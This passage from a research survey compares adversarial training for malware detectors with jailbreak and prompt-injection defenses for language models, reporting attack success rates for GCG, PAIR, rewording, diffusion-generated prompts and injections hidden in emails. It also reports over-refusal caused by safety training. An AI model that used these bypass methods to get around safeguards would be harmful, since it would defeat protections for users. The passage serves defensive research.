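*One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a more favorable result for malicious software packages, such as those that attackers upload to PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best detector caught 95% of unaltered malicious packages but only 24% of obfuscated ones. Adversarial training made this detector much more resistant to the obfuscation, and it still caught as many unaltered packages. The obfuscation isn't limited to adding features, so the result doesn't apply directly to the detectors in the Windows and Android studies.

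### Linear models lose the most

How much robust training hurts performance also depends on the type of model. Bostani and colleagues measured F1 with no attack, using Android apps from 2016 to 2018, about a tenth of which were malware. The table compares ordinary training with adversarial training on three attacks.

| Features and model | Training budget | Ordinary | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
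| DREBIN, neural network | 50 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| DREBIN, linear model | 100 | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| DREBIN, decision tree | 70 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| RAMDA, neural network | 90 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| RAMDA, linear model | 25 | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |
| RAMDA, decision tree | 75 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |

Neural networks lost at most 1.5 F1 points. The rise from 88.9 to 89.7 probably isn't a real improvement, since Bostani and colleagues note that F1 can vary between runs with identical settings. PGD training lowered the linear model's F1 by 13.5 points with DREBIN features and by 19.5 with RAMDA's shorter list.

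A linear model has only one weight for each feature, so to stop an attacker from exploiting a benign-looking feature, training has to weaken that feature's effect in every program, including benign ones that need it for a low score. A neural network can reduce the effect mainly in programs that also have suspicious features. In a monotone detector, no feature can lower a program's score, which helps explain the F1 losses that Herzog and colleagues measured.

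Bostani and colleagues suggest another reason for the losses. PGD and JSMA can produce vectors that no working app would have, and training on them may distort the boundary between malware and benign apps. PK-Greedy training lowered the linear models' clean performance by at most one point, but a loss that small can simply mean that training changed little. It also gave the models less protection. With DREBIN features, it raised their robustness against PK-Greedy by 9.7 points, compared with 46.1 for PGD training.

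Robust training sometimes lowers clean performance only slightly or not at all. The neural network trained on EvadeDroid with RAMDA features had an F1 of 82.3, only half a point below the ordinary network, and was among the most robust in the study. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, adversarial training stopped about 95% of attacks without lowering clean performance, though the attacks were fairly weak.

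An F1 score doesn't determine the false alarm rate. If a tenth of the apps are malware, a detector with an F1 of 72.6 could catch 90% of the malware and flag 6.4% of benign apps, or catch 60% and flag only 0.6%. These detectors would be very different to use, but readers can't tell them apart from the published F1 scores.

### How much altered malware to use

Bostani and colleagues also measured clean performance as they raised the share of malware altered in each training epoch. The neural networks lost little clean performance. The linear model became much more robust (by more than 60% with PGD and DREBIN features), but its F1 fell sharply. They recommend starting with a small share and raising it while checking both clean performance and robustness, and advise against altering all the malware when training a linear model.

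*One Detector Fits All* reports a similar limit. Adding altered packages improved performance at first, but adding too many made it worse.

A larger budget can have the same effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested adversarial training on Magika, a model that identifies file types. Accuracy on unaltered files was 99% without adversarial training, 97% after training against changes to 10 bytes, and below 90% after training against changes to 15 bytes. Magika reads bytes, not yes-or-no features, so the exact figures don't apply here. But at Magika's scale, even a small drop in accuracy affects millions of users, according to the paper.

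Adversarial training's effect on clean performance can also change over time. *REPLICANT* reports that adversarial training lowered F1 in the first month of testing, but that training on REPLICANT's varied samples slightly helped most of the classifiers in later months, as malware changed. Testing only on apps from the training period could therefore overstate the long-term harm to clean performance.

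### What PAD-SMA costs

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi measured the clean performance of PAD-SMA, the two-model system, on Malscan, where half the apps are malware. They calculated the results twice, because apps that only the second model flagged could be counted either as malware or as undecided.

| Defense | Malware missed | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13% | 3.13% | 97.38% | – |
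| AT-rFGSM | 1.13% | 6.45% | 96.24% | – |
| AT-MaxMA | 0.77% | 9.61% | 94.86% | – |
| PAD-SMA, flagged apps count as malware | 0.81% | 10.43% | 94.43% | – |
| PAD-SMA, flagged apps left undecided | 0.86% | 7.86% | 95.62% | 4.56% |

Treating flagged apps as malware lowers accuracy by three percentage points but more than triples the false-positive rate. In a million apps, 1% of them malicious, PAD-SMA would catch 132 more malicious apps than the undefended network but raise 72,270 more false alarms. The share of correct alarms would fall from 24% to about 9%.

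Leaving apps undecided improves the figures partly because the hardest cases are no longer counted, but someone still has to examine those apps. DNN+, another system with a second model, had the highest accuracy in the comparison, 98.12%, but it set aside about 5% of the apps. When those apps were counted as malware, its false-positive rate rose from 2.23% to 6.22%.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also cite the amount of computation PAD-SMA requires as a drawback, but the measurements come from Li and colleagues, who designed the system. PAD-SMA took the longest to train of all the defenses they compared, because it trains two models and runs several attacks at each training step. Checking one app took an average of 1.72 seconds on DREBIN and 8.91 seconds on Malscan with one processor core, or 0.52 and 2.79 seconds with six. Most of this time probably goes to extracting features, which every detector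 in the comparison has to do, so PAD-SMA adds computing time mainly during training.

Realistic attacks make training far slower. Bostani and colleagues report that PGD and JSMA need at most 0.09 seconds to alter a sample, while PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid need more than 200 seconds if they edit the app itself. Precomputing how each edit changes the features reduced this to about one second. Even then, training a neural network with PK-Greedy could take about 15 hours per epoch on a powerful graphics processor.

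## The same training problem in language models

A language model's input is also discrete. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between two others. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers get around this with jailbreaks, in which they reword a request or add text to it until the model answers.

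Adversarial training works much as it does for malware. A search alters harmful requests to get a harmful answer from the current model, and the trainer then adjusts the model to refuse the altered versions. *MixAT* (2025) describes a common loss for this, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced. If x̂ is the altered version of a harmful request, the trainer minimizes the average of

ln p(harmful answer | x̂) − ln p(refusal | x̂) − ln p(good answer | ordinary request).

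The first term makes the harmful answer less likely, and the second makes a refusal more likely. The third keeps the model useful, just as the benign programs in a batch keep a malware detector useful.

| | Malware detector | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Bits that record which features are present | Tokens in order |
| Search over real inputs | Flip the bits with the largest estimated effect | Swap in the tokens with the largest estimated effect |
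| Continuous search | Raise feature values by fractions, then round | Shift the tokens' embeddings, usually without rounding |
| Mixture of attacks | Keep the most damaging of several altered vectors | Combine rewording, added tokens and shifted embeddings |
| False alarm | Flagging a benign program | Refusing a harmless request |

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) traces the token swaps to HotFlip, a 2018 attack on text classifiers, and GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a 2023 attack on language models. Both use gradients to choose swaps, so their estimates of a swap's effect can be wrong, as they can in bit-flip searches.

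### Training on inputs that no text can produce

R2D2, the method of Mazeika and colleagues, runs GCG inside the training loop, which is very slow. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaces GCG with a search over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The method, CAT, takes ten gradient steps per search and lets each embedding move by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length, depending on the model. One training step took 3.2 seconds with CAT, compared with 1,568 seconds with R2D2.

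Unlike dFGSM, CAT never rounds its result, so the model trains on inputs that don't correspond to any text. The training still helped against real text attacks. When the team fine-tuned one model the same way but without the attack, the model gained no robustness, so the embedding changes were responsible. The team also found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they computed it from only four models.

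Later work gives some theoretical support. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyzes why training on altered embeddings can protect against altered prompts. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on added text of one length can protect against added text that is quadratically longer. Bostani and colleagues found that the training budget had no such regular effect for malware.

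The size of CAT's benefit is less certain. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. *MixAT* reported rates of 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT, using the released models. Both tests used only about 40 requests from the same benchmark, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. The results probably differ because the two teams ran the attack or judged the answers differently.

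### Mixtures, and an attack outside the mixture

*MixAT* first rewords a harmful request and then shifts the embeddings of the reworded version. If R(x) is the set of rewordings of x, its allowed set is

{ x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), length of δ at most ε }.

Half of the training batches use reworded requests and half use the originals, and both halves have shifted embeddings. By contrast, Li and Li's mixture for malware keeps the attacks separate.

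The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. "Any test" is the share of 40 harmful requests to which the model gave a harmful answer, either when asked directly or under at least one of six attacks. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Trained with | Rewording | GCG | Any test | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
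| No defense | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 40.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rewording only | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Rewording and CAT, separately | 2.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

As with malware, a model trained on one attack resisted that attack and often failed against another. R2D2 blocked GCG completely but gave harmful answers to 65% of reworded requests, while a model trained only on rewording resisted rewording but often failed against GCG. The mixtures did much better overall. Separate training did worse than MixAT by only three requests here, but it also did worse on Llama 3 (37.5% versus 25%). Adding GCG to a tenth of the training samples made training almost eight times slower.

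*MixAT* also tried making all the altered requests in advance, against the original model. The "any test" rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. This is good evidence that making new attacks during training matters for language models too.

Adversarial training makes language models refuse many more harmless requests. After MixAT training, Zephyr answered 74% of the harmless requests and Llama 3 only 40%, compared with 98% before training. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were phrased as similar commands. Ordinary knowledge tests didn't reveal this problem because they didn't use the chat format in which the model had learned to refuse.

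Even models trained on the mixtures remained highly vulnerable to one attack. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 models with an attack that uses a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given answer. The attack succeeded on 88% of requests against CAT and 77% against MixAT with GCG. In the other four tests, attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time against that MixAT model.

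Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training has two sources of error. The search may miss the worst change to a training request, and the training requests may not cover the ways people naturally phrase things. Their method, DAT, uses the diffusion model to generate varied prompts and then applies CAT to them. It lowered the new attack's success rate to 32%, and at least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests. However, DAT's training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the new attack, so the 32% does not measure resistance to an unfamiliar attack. A version of DAT without CAT's embedding search lowered the diffusion attack's success rate to 23%, but it gave harmful answers to 88% of requests under an attack that makes random changes. Bostani and colleagues similarly found that protection depends on which features training covers.

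### A stronger search against hidden instructions

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defense, trains on simple injections written in advance. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a model trained on much stronger injections. For each training sample, one language model proposes eight injections, the current model responds to them, and another model scores the responses. This process repeats 30 times, and the current model is then trained on the best of the 240 injections.

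They also changed the training target. Meta-SecAlign's loss keeps the model close to the undefended model's behavior on injected inputs, which is the behavior the defense is supposed to remove. The SecPO loss instead uses

target(answer | input with injection) = undefended model(answer | same input without injection).

The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B. The fixed test uses prepared injections, while the other three attacks adapt to the model.

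| Training | Fixed test | Genetic search | Tree search | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| With the stronger search | – | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| With the SecPO loss as well | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

The second row most closely parallels the tests that exposed weak searches in malware detection. A model that looked almost perfect against prepared attacks failed against most adaptive ones. The last two rows are encouraging because none of the three adaptive attacks appeared in training, and average performance on six ordinary benchmarks didn't fall. However, two of the attacks resemble the training search because they also use a language model to refine the injection. None of the three uses the target model's parameters, so these tests don't replace testing with a strong white-box attack.

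Chen and colleagues also tried a search over embeddings and did not find it effective for this task. CAT's success against jailbreaks therefore doesn't mean that a continuous search that takes little compute is enough for every task.

Training on a fixed set of strong examples worked better than the early malware experiments might suggest. The team trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the 19,157 samples made against Llama. The genetic search's success rate fell from 93.7% with Meta-SecAlign to 60.9% with the old loss and 13.3% with the SecPO loss. Grosse and colleagues had retrained on at most 250 evasive samples that mostly added the same few features, so differences in the size and variety of the training sets may explain much of the gap.

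### Where the likeness comes from

CAT, MixAT, DAT and SecPO all trace adversarial training to work on image classifiers. Al-Dujaili and colleagues also set out to adapt methods for continuous inputs. None of these papers traces the work on language models back to malware detectors, but the two fields are similar in that both adapted the same method to discrete inputs.

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) treats text and malware attacks as the same problem of choosing at most m parts of the input to change. Finding the best choice is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. But if each further change helps less as others accumulate, a greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Lei and colleagues proved that two simplified kinds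 of text network have this property, and their experiments covered only text. A malware detector does not have the property if two features can fool it only together.

*Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024) likewise treats malware classification and text classification as related problems. It describes an attack on malware bytes that searches over embeddings and rounds each result to the nearest real byte. *Improving Robustness of Malware Classifiers using Adversarial Strings* (2021) compares training on altered strings with training on altered internal representations. It cites earlier work on text, so any borrowing there went from text to malware.

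### No fixed set of changes and no fixed label

Attackers who write text aren't limited to additions, so the trainer has no exact set of possible changes like S(x). They can reword, translate or reorder a request, and even an added sentence can change the meaning of the sentences around it. In the closest case, prompt injection, Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can add text to the untrusted data but can't change the user's instruction. CAT's limit on embedding changes is convenient for training but doesn't describe what attackers can write.

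Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the lack of such limits makes progress on language models hard to measure. Researchers limit how much an attack can change an image because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. A jailbreak needs no limit on the input because it succeeds if the output is harmful, whatever the input looks like.

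The correct answer is also harder to define for a language model. A malware detector has only one wrong answer to avoid on an altered sample, but a language model can give many harmful answers, and making one less likely may barely affect the others. Prompt injection is again closer to malware detection, because the model's answer to the same input without the injection can serve as the target.

Judging whether an attack succeeded can introduce errors. Chen and colleagues manually checked 1,024 outputs and found that a benchmark's official rule, which looks for a particular word, had wrongly counted 67 as successful attacks. When they instead required nine judgments from three language models to agree, they found no errors on the same outputs. Rando and colleagues warn that a defense with a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same attacks the judge misses.

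They also consider the opposing view that jailbreaks are the easier problem, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful task into questions that look harmless. They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding work on narrow, formally defined problems. Addition-only malware detection is one such problem, which is why monotone detectors can be proven robust to added features.

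### Partial counterparts to a monotone detector

The closest thing to a monotone guarantee for text protects a filter that screens prompts, not the language model itself. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed erase-and-check, which removes up to d tokens from a prompt in different ways, runs the filter on every shortened version, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds at most d tokens to a prompt that the filter would catch, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt, so erase-and-check still flags it.

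The same idea would work on feature vectors. A detector that flagged a program whenever any subset of its features looked malicious would be monotone, because adding a feature only creates more subsets to check. But there are too many subsets to check in practice, and text has the same problem. For a 100-token prompt and a limit of 20 erased tokens, erase-and-check has to check 20 shortened versions if the attacker can only add text at the end. It has to check about 2,000 if the attacker can insert one block anywhere, and more than 5 × 10^20 if the added tokens can be scattered.

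For additions at the end, with a limit of 20, the guarantee covered 92% of harmful prompts and the system accepted 97% of safe ones when Llama 2 was the filter. A smaller trained classifier raised these figures to 100% and 98%. These results are much better than the corresponding ones for malware, but the guarantee doesn't cover rewording or longer additions. Kumar and colleagues mention one malware defense, but only as an example of methods that allow small changes and therefore don't suit jailbreaks.

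In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) put non-negative weights inside a language model. They restricted the layers that process each token separately, but not attention, which combines information across tokens. In a small model that summarizes text, attack success fell from about 69% to 19%. The model as a whole is not monotone, so its robustness is not guaranteed. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the restriction works partly by shrinking the gradients that attacks follow. Smaller gradients could mean the model is harder to fool, or only that gradient attacks are worse at finding the inputs that fool it, as happened with defensive distillation.
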